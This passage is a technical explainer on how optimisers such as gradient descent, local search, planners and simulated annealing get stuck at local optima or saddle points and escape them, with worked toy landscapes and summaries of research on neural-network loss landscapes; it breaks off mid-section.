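# Whether Capable Planners Escape Local Optima, and When Optimisation Makes Systems Fragile

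## Local optima, stuck states and planners

Optimisation is the search for the choice that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible, such as the shortest delivery route or the neural network settings that give the fewest errors. Practical problems usually have too many options for a program to check them all, so most programs start from one option and improve it by small changes. Such a program can get stuck at a local optimum, where no change it can make helps, although a better option exists further away. Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all neural-network training, can end at a local optimum, and so can programs that draw up timetables or plan a robot's movements.

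People who build such systems also worry that a successful search may produce a result so closely fitted to the search conditions that it does badly once those conditions change.

### Objective, neighbourhood and optimum

The objective is the quantity an optimiser tries to raise or lower. It is usually called a score or height when higher is better, and a loss or cost when lower is better. D2L's *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that a maximisation problem can be turned into a minimisation problem by flipping the sign of the objective.

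The neighbourhood is the set of solutions an optimiser can consider one step from its current solution. For strings of zeros and ones, a common neighbourhood is every string that differs in one digit. Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel (2025), in *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes*, define a landscape as the combination of the possible solutions, the objective and the neighbourhood. Since the neighbourhood comes from the search algorithm, they treat the landscape as dependent on the algorithm too. The image of peaks and valleys, which goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in 1932, can hide this dependence because places in a mountain range have fixed neighbours, while the programmer of a timetabling problem chooses which timetables count as neighbours.

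A local optimum is a point that nothing in its neighbourhood improves on. It is also a global optimum if nothing anywhere improves on it. A row of nine positions is enough to show the difference:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

A climber that can move one position left or right, and moves only when the new position is higher, goes from position 0 to 1 to 2 and stops there, because position 2 has height 6 and its neighbours have heights 4 and 5. The nearest better point is position 6, with height 7, and the way there crosses a valley that drops to height 3. The exit distance, the number of steps from a stuck state to the nearest better value, is four. The global optimum is position 7, with height 9.

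Position 2 is a local optimum only for a climber with those moves. A climber that can move up to three positions at a time is still stuck there, because the best height it can reach is 5. If it can move up to four, it can reach position 6, so position 2 is no longer a local optimum, even though no height has changed. Adding a different kind of move can also free the climber. Suppose it keeps its single steps and gains a reflection that moves it from position *p* to position 8 − *p*. From position 2, the reflection takes it to position 6, and a single step then takes it to the top.

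*A Tutorial on Variable Neighborhood Search* (Hansen and Mladenović, 2003) notes that a local minimum for one neighbourhood need not be a local minimum for another, while a global minimum is a local minimum for every possible neighbourhood. Where an optimiser gets stuck therefore depends on both the problem and the moves that define the neighbourhood, and an observer cannot separate the two just by seeing that it is stuck.

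It is sometimes possible to prove how much a new kind of move can do. *Combinatorial Landscape Analysis for Dominating Set and Vertex Coloring* (Gasse, Heinen and colleagues, 2026) studies the task of picking as few points of a graph as possible so that every point is either picked or linked to a picked one. If a graph has a hub linked to five outer points, picking the hub alone is enough. Picking the five outer points also works, but a program that can only add or drop one point at a time is stuck there. Dropping an outer point leaves it uncovered, which carries a heavy penalty, and adding the hub raises the number of picked points to six. If the program can also swap a picked point for an unpicked one, it can swap an outer point for the hub, which keeps the number at five, and then drop the other four.

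The hub is a simple case of a tree, a graph without loops, and Gasse and colleagues prove that on every tree the exchange move removes all local optima that are not global. On a family of graphs built from six-point rings, such optima remain even with exchanges. Gasse and colleagues also caution that when there are no such optima, a climber is only guaranteed to reach the top eventually, and the route may be very long.

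### Plateaus, saddle points and basins

The exchange in the hub example leaves the cost at 5, so a program that accepts only improving steps would reject it. This is a small example of a plateau, a region where the available steps change the objective little or not at all. Definitions of a local optimum differ in how they treat flat regions. The common definition, used by Hansen and Mladenović, requires only that no neighbour be better, so a point in the middle of a flat region counts even if a point at the region's edge has a better neighbour. Gasse and colleagues use a stricter definition. They treat a connected flat region as a unit and call it locally optimal when every step off it worsens the objective.

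Nearly flat ground also causes trouble in continuous problems. D2L gives the example of minimising tanh(*x*), an S-shaped curve, starting from *x* = 4, where the slope is about 0.0013. The function falls to the left, but a method whose steps are proportional to the slope will take a very long time to make much progress.

A saddle point is a point where the gradient is zero, meaning the surface is level, and the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. For example, *x*² − *y*² has a saddle at the origin, where it curves up along *x* and down along *y*. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) calls a saddle strict when the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has a negative eigenvalue, which means the surface curves downward in some direction. At a degenerate saddle, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. The function *x*³, for example, has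 zero slope and zero curvature at *x* = 0, and only its third derivative shows that it falls to the left. An optimiser that measures slope and curvature can therefore detect the way down from a strict saddle but not from a degenerate one. The paper also counts local maxima as saddle points, which is broader than the usual definition.

The last geometric term is the basin, the set of starting points from which a given optimiser reaches the same optimum. *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes* (2026) defines it formally for local search and concludes that the search finds a global optimum only if it starts inside that optimum's basin. On the nine positions, a climber that always takes the higher of its two neighbours ends at position 2 from any start between 0 and 4, and at position 7 from any start between 5 and 8. A climber that starts at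 a random position therefore has a four in nine chance of reaching the global optimum at position 7. When the best basin covers only a tiny fraction of the search space, a single random start has only a tiny chance of reaching the global optimum.

### Gradient descent, local search and planning

Gradient descent works on problems where the choice is a list of continuous numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss, ∇*f*(*x*), and moves in the opposite direction to the new point *x* − *η*∇*f*(*x*), where *η* is a positive step size. Suppose a smooth curve is drawn through the nine heights of the toy landscape, and the loss is 9 minus the height. From position 0 the loss falls to the right, so the method moves right. With small steps it slows as the curve levels off and stops near position 2. Jin and colleagues restate a well-known guarantee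 for this method. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most *ℓ* and the step size is 1/*ℓ*, the method reaches a point whose gradient is no larger than a tolerance *ε* within *ℓ*(*f*(*x*₀) − *f**)/*ε*² steps, where *f*(*x*₀) is the starting loss and *f** is the lowest possible loss. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. The guarantee covers only the size of the gradient, so that point may be near a global minimum, a poor local minimum or a saddle.

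Local search does the same job when the options are discrete and there is no slope to follow. The program evaluates neighbours of the current solution, moves to a better one, and repeats until no neighbour is better. The one-step climber is an example. One version of local search examines the whole neighbourhood and takes the best improvement, while another takes the first improvement it finds, which takes less computation per step. On the toy landscape, the choice between them matters only when the search starts at position 4, the valley floor. The best-improvement version compares a height of 5 on the left with 4 on the right, steps left, and ends at position 2. A first-improvement version that tests the right side first accepts the 4 and climbs to position 7. It reaches the better result by luck, since it would also have ended at position 2 if it had tested the left side first.

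A planner is a system that uses a model to evaluate sequences of steps before taking any of them. Geffner and Bonet (2013), in *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning*, describe planning as deriving behaviour automatically from a model of actions, sensors and goals. *Planning with Expectation Models for Control* (2021) describes the central operation as rolling out hypothetical scenarios in the model and computing their expected outcomes. Suppose a planner at position 2 has a correct list of the nine heights and judges each sequence by the height at the end. With sequences of up to three steps, it finds nothing above 6 and stays. With four steps, it finds "right, right, right, right", which ends at height 7. It can accept the dip on the way because it has already computed the height at the end. The planner searches a larger neighbourhood, made of whole sequences,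 without having to walk them. This requires more evaluations, since two choices at each step give up to 16 sequences of four steps, and each further step doubles the count. Geffner and Bonet warn that when the model has a compact description, planning is intractable in the worst case for every kind of model they consider.

### Four meanings of "more capable"

"More capable" can mean at least four things for an optimiser, and they behave differently at position 2.

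The simplest change is to add more computation. A one-step climber with a thousand times the computation reaches position 2 sooner but then stays there, because its rule allows no further move. The extra computation helps only if the program uses it differently, for instance to try new starting points or consider longer sequences of moves.

A planner with deeper lookahead evaluates longer sequences of steps. On the toy landscape, a planner that looks three steps ahead does no better than the climber, but one that looks four steps ahead escapes the local optimum. Someone who tested only depths of one, two and three would reasonably but wrongly conclude that deeper lookahead doesn't help.

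A better model of the world is a separate matter from depth. Suppose a planner looks exactly four steps ahead but its model lists position 6 at height 5 when the true height is 7. It will stay at position 2 and, by its own model, it will be right to. Correcting that one entry frees it. An error in the other direction can do harm. If the model puts height 7 at position 5, where the true height is 4, a planner limited to three steps will cross the valley floor for a prize that does not exist. (On this particular landscape it would then be one step from position 6, which is again luck.)

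A richer set of moves changes which solutions count as neighbours, as the reflection did. Hansen and Mladenović report an example from clustering, which sorts data points into groups around central points. On large problems, two standard methods, which reassign points or recompute centres, sometimes ended with errors more than 100 percent above the best known level. Adding a "jump" that moves a centre straight onto a data point greatly improved the results. But making more changes per move can greatly increase the number of neighbours to search. A string of 100 binary digits has 100 neighbours at one flip, 4,950 at two and 161,700 at three. Hansen and Mladenović warn that searches with moves of three or more changes can take longer than an exact algorithm on small or medium-sized problems.

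The four can substitute for one another up to a point. A reflection move gives a one-step climber the same benefit that four-step lookahead gives a planner, and both use computation. But the four can't be reduced to a single scale, so anyone who claims that a "stronger" system escapes local optima more often needs to say which of them increased.

### Fragility

Fragility, or brittleness, is a large loss of performance after a small or unplanned change in conditions. A system can be fragile at a global optimum as easily as at a local one, because fragility depends on how performance responds to change. Three kinds of change can cause such a loss.

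The environment can change. Suppose a system has settled at position 7, and that position's height then drops from 9 to 1 while positions 6 and 8 keep their heights of 7 and 8. The system's choice was sound given the old heights, but it is now at the lowest point in the row. The harm depends partly on whether the system can search again, since one step in either direction would recover most of the loss.

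The objective can change, or can turn out to be a proxy for the one that matters. In neural network training, for example, the optimiser lowers the average loss on a finite set of examples, while the user cares about the expected loss on all the data the network might encounter. D2L illustrates the gap with two curves. The true loss is *x* cos(π*x*), and the training loss adds a ripple of 0.2 cos(5π*x*). The training loss is lowest near *x* = 1.0 and the true loss near *x* = 1.1. The mismatch does little harm here, since the true loss is −1 at the first point and about −1.05 at its minimum. Fragility depends on how steeply the true objective worsens between the two points, so a mismatch alone does not make a system fragile.

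A system's own parameters can change while the environment and the objective stay the same. Engineers may round a network's weights to save memory or train it further on a new task, and a machine part may come out slightly off its specified size. On the toy landscape, such a change is a slip along the row. A slip of one position loses at most 2 units of height from either peak. A slip of two can lose 5 units from position 7, the higher peak, and 4 from position 2. Measured by worst-case height lost, the higher peak is therefore more fragile under the larger slip but no more fragile under the smaller one. Measured as a share of starting height, position 2 loses more in both cases.

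When does having more computation, more lookahead, a better model or more available moves help a stuck optimiser escape more reliably? And when does an optimiser's success at its objective, under the conditions it was built for, make it lose more after its environment, objective or parameters change?

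## Where gradient descent stalls in neural networks

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Training changes the weights to lower the loss. The loss landscape is the loss plotted as a surface over all possible settings of the weights, so a network with a million weights has a landscape with a million horizontal directions. Gradient descent uses only the local slope of this surface to decide how to change the weights.

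Much of this landscape repeats itself. If an engineer swaps two units in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) along with their connections, the network still computes the same function. A minimum with 17 distinct units in that layer therefore has about 356 trillion copies. All have the same loss, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. Training can stall at points where the slope is zero but a lower loss exists elsewhere. Some of these points are spurious local minima, meaning local minima that are not global. Others are saddle points, which often have plateaus around them. On a graph of loss against training time, both can look like a flat line.

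### Saddles and minima in high dimensions

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points are a greater difficulty than local minima when a network has many weights. A rough calculation shows why the number of weights matters. A point of zero slope is a local minimum only if the surface curves upward in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024 with ten weights and negligible with a million. Curvatures in a real network are not independent, and Dauphin and colleagues made a more careful case using statistical physics, random matrix theory and experiments. They also pointed out that the high-error plateaus around saddle points can slow learning so much that the network appears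 to be stuck in a local minimum.

An argument about typical surfaces can't rule out bad minima in a particular kind of network. To do that, researchers studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them. Such a network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so it can only compute what a single matrix could. It has little practical use, but its loss still depends on the weights in a complicated way because the matrices multiply each other.

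Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum of a linear network with one hidden layer and squared loss is global, and they conjectured the same for deeper linear networks. Kawaguchi proved it for any depth in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016), under some conditions on the data, and showed that every other point of zero gradient is a saddle. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) shows that, for a class of linear networks, every local minimum is global under any convex differentiable loss. It also shows that a linear network can have local minima that are not global if the convex loss is not differentiable.

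Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, removed most of the remaining conditions for squared loss. They require only that no input feature be a linear combination of the others, and they construct a path of decreasing loss from every saddle to a global minimum. They also ran gradient descent 50 times on random problems, for 2,000 steps each, and no run settled at a saddle. These test networks had a single hidden layer, which is the easier case.

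### Two factors and three

The smallest linear network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden unit and one output, so it has two weights, *a* and *b*. If the input and target are both 1, the loss is (*ab* − 1)²/2. The loss is zero wherever *ab* = 1. The only other point of zero gradient is the origin, where the loss is 1/2.

At the origin, the second derivatives in *a* alone and in *b* alone are both 0, and the mixed second derivative is −1. The Hessian therefore has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Its eigenvalues are −1 along *a* = *b* and +1 along *a* = −*b*, so the origin is a strict saddle.

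Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become very small, with time equal to the number of steps multiplied by the step size. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, and each obeys

d*a*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *a*²).

Near the origin this is almost d*a*/d*t* = *a*, so *a* grows exponentially. Going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes ln 50 plus a small correction, or about 4 units of time.

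Lejay and colleagues use the same example to show that *a*² − *b*² never changes under gradient flow. Since this quantity is zero at the origin, the flow can end there only if it starts on the line *b* = −*a*. If it starts slightly off that line, it slows down near the saddle at the origin and then moves away.

Now suppose the network has another hidden layer and a third weight, so that the loss is (*abc* − 1)²/2. Every second derivative at the origin contains at least one weight as a factor, so the whole Hessian is zero there. The way down appears only in the third derivatives. With all three weights equal, the loss near the origin is roughly 1/2 − *a*³, and gradient flow gives

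d*a*/d*t* = *a*²(1 − *a*³).

The growth rate now shrinks along with the weight. Integrating from 0.01 to 0.5 gives 1/0.01 − 1/0.5 plus a small correction, or about 98 units of time. The weight takes about half of that time to grow from 0.01 to 0.02, while the loss falls only from 0.499999 to 0.499992. An engineer who stopped the run there could easily mistake this plateau for a local minimum.

The difference grows quickly with more weights or a smaller start. The table gives the time for equal weights to reach 0.5.

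| Weights in a row | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 998 |
| 4 | about 5,000 | about 500,000 |

A saddle is first-order if its second derivatives reveal a direction of descent, second-order if finding one takes the third derivatives, and so on. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, reports that in linear networks the order of the saddle at the origin equals the number of hidden layers, whatever their width. Innocenti also notes that noisy gradient descent can take exponentially long near some strict saddles, but can effectively get stuck at degenerate ones.

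Depth makes the flat region possible, but how long training spends there depends on the starting weights. The slow times in the table require all the weights to start small. If *a* starts at 1 while *b* and *c* start at 0.01, the three-weight network starts near a strict saddle instead, and *b* and *c* reach 0.5 in about 4 units of time.

Innocenti also proves that a different training method, predictive coding, can remove this flat region. It lets the activities of the network's units settle before each weight update. In a linear network, this amounts to descending a rescaled version of the loss. For three weights, with *a* in the last layer, the rescaled loss is (*abc* − 1)² divided by 2(1 + *a*² + *a*²*b*²). Near the origin this is about 1/2 − *a*²/2, which curves downward in *a*, so the saddle is strict again. The same holds at any depth. According to Innocenti, the settling phase requires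 orders of magnitude more computation than standard training on ordinary graphics processors.

### Spurious minima in ReLU networks

Most networks in use have nonlinear units, so the guarantee for linear networks does not apply to them. A common nonlinear unit is the ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied networks that add up the outputs of *k* ReLUs. The inputs followed a normal distribution, and the target was another network of the same form, whose weight vectors had length one and were at right angles to each other. A perfect solution therefore existed, but they gave a computer-assisted proof that spurious local minima can also exist when *k* is between 6 and 20.

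Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the right angles are not a very special case. Safran and Shamir conclude that nearly all target networks of these sizes have the problem when the input dimension is high. In their experiments, gradient descent often ended at such minima, and more often as the networks grew. But giving the trained network slightly more units than the target seemed to remove most of the problem.

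Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, worked out what these minima look like when a "student" network is trained to match a target network, the "teacher". The loss depends only on how the student's weight vectors overlap with each other and with the teacher's, so they replaced the full set of weights with equations for these overlaps. The equations are exact and do not depend on the input dimension. They solved them numerically for a teacher with 17 units, from 10,000 random starts at each student width.

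The final losses clustered at a few separate levels, each corresponding to a particular number of student units that pointed away from their teacher vectors. Huang and colleagues call these units anti-aligned. The gradient should turn a single anti-aligned unit back towards its teacher vector, but the other units adjust to offset its error. Once they have, the gradient is zero and the unit stays where it is. Turning it would raise the loss unless the others undid their adjustments at the same time, and no small change to the weights can lower the loss by doing both.

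The next table shows where the runs ended.

| Anti-aligned units at the end | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0.00% |

With exactly as many units as the teacher, the student found the perfect solution in only about one run in eight. More computation would not have helped the other runs, since they had settled at points that attract the flow. Extra units did help. This is overparameterisation in the sense of giving a network more units than it needs to represent the target. (Practitioners often use the word for having more weights than training examples, which is a different comparison.)

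An extra unit changes the landscape much as an extra move changed the row of nine positions. If the student is at one of the old minima and gains a unit with zero weights, its output stays the same, but it has new directions in which to change. Huang and colleagues shifted the weights slightly at such points and let gradient descent continue. The student returned to the old minimum without an extra unit but moved away with one, because the minimum had become a saddle.

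Some minima remain in the wider network. Huang and colleagues found no stable solution with a single anti-aligned unit once the student had 18 units, but solutions with two or more persisted. Some of these are new arrangements that do not exist in the narrower network. The share of runs ending with four anti-aligned units rose slightly, from 7.55 to 8.99 percent. About 19 percent of the runs at this width ended in solutions that the table's five rows do not cover.

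The exact size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues write that one extra unit brought nearly all runs to zero loss, but their table gives 59 percent. For plain gradient descent with two extra units, a second table in the same paper, which compares training methods, gives 77.50 percent instead of 99.63 percent. Both tables show a large improvement over 13 percent, so that finding seems safe to rely on.

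One training method in this comparison keeps the student's weight vectors at a fixed length and at right angles to each other. The correct units then cannot change length to offset a wrong one, so the minima described above cannot exist. Even without those minima, the runs with this method did not converge within 12 million steps.

### A minimum that extra width does not remove

Even a very wide network can have spurious minima, although the table might suggest otherwise. *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the teacher has three ReLU units in two dimensions, with unit weight vectors at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. The loss has a spurious local minimum for every student with three or more units.

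The minimum remains in wider networks because the additional units can duplicate an existing one. Zimmermann and colleagues show that one of the three student units can be split into several that point in the same direction and share its weight, and the result is still a local minimum. A student with a thousand units can therefore be at a local minimum where it computes exactly what three units would. They also prove that in this two-dimensional setting, at any stopping point where the student's output weights are all positive, its units point in at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units, however wide the student is. Here that limit is six.

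Adding a skip connection to the architecture does remove this minimum. The connection multiplies the input by learned weights and adds the result to the output, bypassing the hidden layer. This helps because the ReLU is the sum of two parts, max(0, *z*) = |*z*|/2 + *z*/2, where the first supplies the bend and the second is linear. In a plain network the same weights control both parts, so a change that improves the bends may make the linear part worse, and training can stop where the two effects balance. A skip connection gives the linear part its own weights, so training can correct it separately.

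Zimmermann and colleagues prove that every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss when the teacher's output weights are positive, its weight vectors lie in one plane, and the student has at least as many units as the teacher. They conjecture that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary, but their proof depends on ordering directions around a circle.

This result is compatible with the figures from Huang and colleagues, because a spurious minimum can exist even if very few random starts lead to it. Zimmermann and colleagues do not estimate how often gradient descent would reach theirs, nor do they claim that any particular algorithm converges quickly once the skip connection is in place.

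### Hard targets without bad minima

Gradient descent cannot solve some problems in a reasonable time, even when their loss landscapes have no bad minima. The standard example is learning the parity of an unknown subset of *n* input bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits in the subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that includes all but one of the right bits scores no better than one that includes none of them. With 30 input bits, there are more than a billion possible subsets.

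A gradient is an average over inputs, and for a parity target such averages carry very little information about which subset is correct. Kearns proved that no method that learns only from averages of limited precision can learn the whole class of parities in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Researchers usually model gradient descent as a method of this kind. The limit does not apply to other methods. If the labels contain no errors, the unknown subset is the solution to a set of linear equations modulo 2, which Gaussian elimination finds quickly.

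ReLU networks of modest size can represent every parity, so they can represent functions that gradient descent cannot learn efficiently. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that bad local minima need not be the reason for this kind of failure. The paper studies tree tensor networks, in which each node combines the vectors from its children by multiplication and addition. The combination is linear in each child's vector when the others are held fixed, as *xy* is linear in *x* for a fixed *y*. If the tree is a single chain, the network is a deep linear network. With branches, it can represent any logical formula that uses each input once, including parity.

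Furman and colleagues prove that, for every target such a network can represent exactly, every minimum-norm local minimum is global. "Minimum-norm" means that no other setting of the weights computes the same function with a smaller sum of squares. In the two-weight example, *a* and *b* must then be equal in size, so *a*² − *b*² is zero. Gradient flow preserves this condition in that example and, as Furman and colleagues show, in all tree tensor networks. Without the condition, they guarantee only that a continuous path leads from any non-optimal point to a lower loss without the loss ever rising, although it may have to stay constant at first.

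These guarantees also cover parity, so the obstacle for a minimum-norm start cannot be a spurious minimum. Furman and colleagues suggest that it is degenerate saddles. They prove that at every non-optimal point of zero gradient, the network uses less than its full capacity, as the two-weight network does at the origin. They then examine one such point for the parity of all *n* inputs, in a balanced tree that takes the inputs in pairs. At this point, every entry of every node is 1/2, and the network gives both answers equal weight whatever the input. The point is a saddle of order at least *n*/2.

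The reason is similar to that in the three-weight example. If one of the bottom nodes keeps its uniform entries, the output does not depend on two of the inputs, and parity is uncorrelated with any function that does not depend on every input. The loss therefore cannot fall until all *n*/2 bottom nodes change, along with the top node, which otherwise gives the two answers equal weight. This makes the reduction in loss a product of at least *n*/2 + 1 small changes. With 32 inputs, moving a distance of 0.1 from the saddle lowers the loss by at most a constant times 10⁻¹⁷.

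Furman and colleagues establish that the absence of spurious minima does not make every target learnable in polynomial time, but they do not prove that degenerate saddles are what makes parity hard. Kearns's theorem concerns the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs, while the saddle occurs for one particular target, the parity of all of them. Furman and colleagues also do not show that gradient descent from a typical start passes near this saddle.

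### From small models to large networks

Nearly all of these theorems, apart from some of the linear results, assume that the target is realisable, meaning that some setting of the weights fits it perfectly. The ReLU and tree-network results also concern the population loss, which is the average over every possible input. Training on a finite sample can add minima that the population loss lacks. Zimmermann and colleagues extend their result to finite samples, but only for minima that remain the lowest point within a fixed distance. Furman and colleagues show that spurious minima can return if the target is not realisable, the loss is not squared error, the weights are not minimum-norm or the network contains loops.

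A large language model is far from these conditions. It has dozens of nonlinear layers with many skip connections, it trains on a finite body of text, and nobody knows the lowest loss its architecture could reach. The Huang experiments used a single layer of about 20 hidden units. Zimmermann and colleagues say their method depends on a formula with no counterpart in deeper networks, and they leave open how skip connections affect the loss landscape of those networks. Everyday experience suggests that large networks train well on the tasks people give them, and Furman and colleagues treat the reason as an open question. Their own result makes architecture alone an unlikely explanation, because any architecture that can represent parity has targets that are hard to learn, whatever the shape of its loss landscape.

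So the small models show several possible causes when the loss of a large network stops falling, but no simple test to tell them apart. A clearly negative eigenvalue in the Hessian means that a small change to the weights can still lower the loss. Finding no negative eigenvalue is much less informative. For example, the Hessian of (*abc* − 1)²/2 has none at the origin, yet the loss can still fall from 1/2 to zero.

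## Methods for leaving a local optimum

A program can leave a strict saddle by making a short move in the right direction. At a true local minimum, every short move raises the loss, so the program can leave only by making a longer jump, accepting a temporary increase in loss, restarting elsewhere or changing its objective. Which method takes the least computation depends on the loss surface between the local minimum and a better point.

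### Random kicks at saddle points

Plain gradient descent slows down near a strict saddle. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the function *x*² − *y*² and a step size of 1/4. Each step halves *x* and multiplies *y* by 1.5. If *y* starts at one millionth, it takes 35 steps to pass 1. Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that if gradient descent from a random start converges, it almost surely ends at a point with no downward curvature, but their theorem doesn't limit the number of steps.

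The number of steps can become enormous when a run meets many saddles in a row. Du and colleagues constructed a smooth function of *d* variables on which gradient descent passes *d* saddles on its way to a local minimum. The way out of each saddle lies along a different variable, and the longer the method stays near one saddle, the closer it comes to the next. Suppose each later variable starts at 1 and halves at every step until its saddle is reached, then grows back towards 1 by a factor of 1.5 per step. If the first saddle takes 10 steps, the second takes about 17, the third about 46 and the tenth about 50,000. Du and colleagues prove that the number of steps on their function grows exponentially with *d*, even from a random start in an ordinary cube. *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2* (Zuo, 2020) gives an example of exponential delay with only two variables.

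Adding a small random displacement removes the problem. Perturbed gradient descent, which Jin and colleagues analysed, takes ordinary steps until the gradient is small. It then adds a random displacement from a ball of small radius *r* and resumes ordinary steps. If the loss has not fallen by a set amount after a fixed number of steps, the program stops and returns the point reached before the displacement. On the function with *d* saddles, each displacement undoes the shrinking, so escaping each saddle takes about the same time.

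Near a strict saddle with one downward direction, the points from which gradient descent stays stuck form a thin, possibly curved sheet. Jin and colleagues could not describe the sheet's exact shape, but they could bound its thickness. They showed that if two points in the ball where the kick can land differ only along the downward direction, and by more than a tiny distance, gradient descent escapes from at least one of them. The sheet therefore fills very little of the ball, so a random kick is unlikely to land in it.

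The guarantee is nearly as good as the one for plain gradient descent. With high probability, the program finds a point where the gradient is at most *ε* and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −√(*ρε*), where *ρ* limits how fast the Hessian can change. The number of steps is still of order 1/*ε*², times the fourth power of a logarithm that includes the number of dimensions. Setting the kick and the stopping rule requires knowing *ρ* and a similar limit on how fast the gradient can change, and both are hard to obtain for a large network. *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm* (2021) reduces the logarithmic factors by using gradients near the saddle to estimate the curvature.

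Neural-network training normally uses noisy gradients, each computed from a few examples. For a perturbed version of that method, *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a bound of order 1/*ε*⁴. With *ε* = 0.01, this factor is 100 million instead of 10,000. If the noisy gradients do not themselves change smoothly, the bound also grows by a factor of *d*, which is a million for a network with a million weights.

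These results cover only strict saddles. A degenerate saddle has no negative eigenvalue, so it meets the condition above and the program may return it. A kick moves the three-weight network of the previous section off the origin, but the loss then falls so slowly that the stopping rule may end the run. A true local minimum also meets the condition. A kick there is too small to leave the basin, so gradient descent goes back to the minimum and the program stops as designed.

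### Accepting worse steps

The Metropolis algorithm can escape a local optimum because it sometimes moves to a worse solution. It proposes a random neighbour and moves there if the neighbour is at least as good as the current solution. If the neighbour is worse by Δ, the algorithm moves there with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Simulated annealing is the same algorithm with a temperature that falls during the run.

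On the row of nine positions, going from position 2 to the valley floor takes two steps, a drop of 1 and then a drop of 2. The probability of accepting both is exp(−3/*T*), about 0.05 at *T* = 1 and 0.0025 at *T* = 0.5. The crossing takes longer than one would expect from these probabilities, because the program proposes left and right equally often and may turn back halfway. The table gives the exact average crossing times, assuming the program stays where it is when it proposes a move off the end of the row.

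| Temperature | Chance of accepting both downhill steps | Average proposals from position 2 to position 7 | Long-run share of time at position 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 65 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 159 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 2,010 | 86% |

A program run at a high temperature crosses to the peak quickly but keeps wandering off it. A lower temperature keeps the program on the peak but makes it take a long time to get there. Annealing starts at a high temperature and finishes at a low one, which is meant to get the program to the peak quickly and keep it there.

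Hajek proved in 1988 how slowly simulated annealing must cool to reach a global optimum. The depth of a local optimum is the smallest drop in value needed to get from it to a higher point, and *D* is the greatest depth of any local optimum that is not global. As the temperature *T* falls to zero, the probability of being at a global optimum tends to 1 if and only if the sum of exp(−*D*/*T*) over all steps is infinite. For the schedule *T* = *c*/ln(*t* + 1), where *t* counts the steps, *c* must therefore be at least *D*.

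On the row of nine, *D* is 3. With *c* = 3, the temperature takes about 3.3 million steps to reach 0.2, while checking all nine positions directly takes nine evaluations. Once settled at that temperature, the program would spend 99 percent of its time at position 7. If *D* were 30, the same kind of schedule would take about 10 trillion steps to reach *T* = 1, and in a real problem nobody knows *D* in advance. Practitioners therefore cool much faster, for example by multiplying the temperature by 0.99 at regular intervals, and keep a record of the best solution so far. Cooling this fast makes the sum finite, so even an endless run may settle at the wrong peak.

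### A valley's length and its depth

A program that never accepts a worse solution can still cross a valley by changing several things at once. The simplest such program is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which works on a string of *n* bits. It flips each bit with probability 1/*n* and keeps the new string if it is no worse. Researchers call methods like this elitist because they never replace the best solution found with a worse one.

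*How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) compares this elitist algorithm with Metropolis on a valley of adjustable length and depth. The valley is a path through the bit strings on which each step flips one bit. It goes down by *d*₁ over *ℓ*₁ steps and then up by a larger *d*₂ over *ℓ*₂ steps. The elitist algorithm has to jump from the start to the first point that is at least as high, a distance of *ℓ*₁ + ⌈*d*₁*ℓ*₂/*d*₂⌉ bits, and its expected time is of order *n* raised to that distance. Metropolis, which flips one bit at a time, needs roughly *n* exp(*d*₁/*T*) evaluations to get down the near side, plus a time proportional to *nℓ*₂ to climb the far side.

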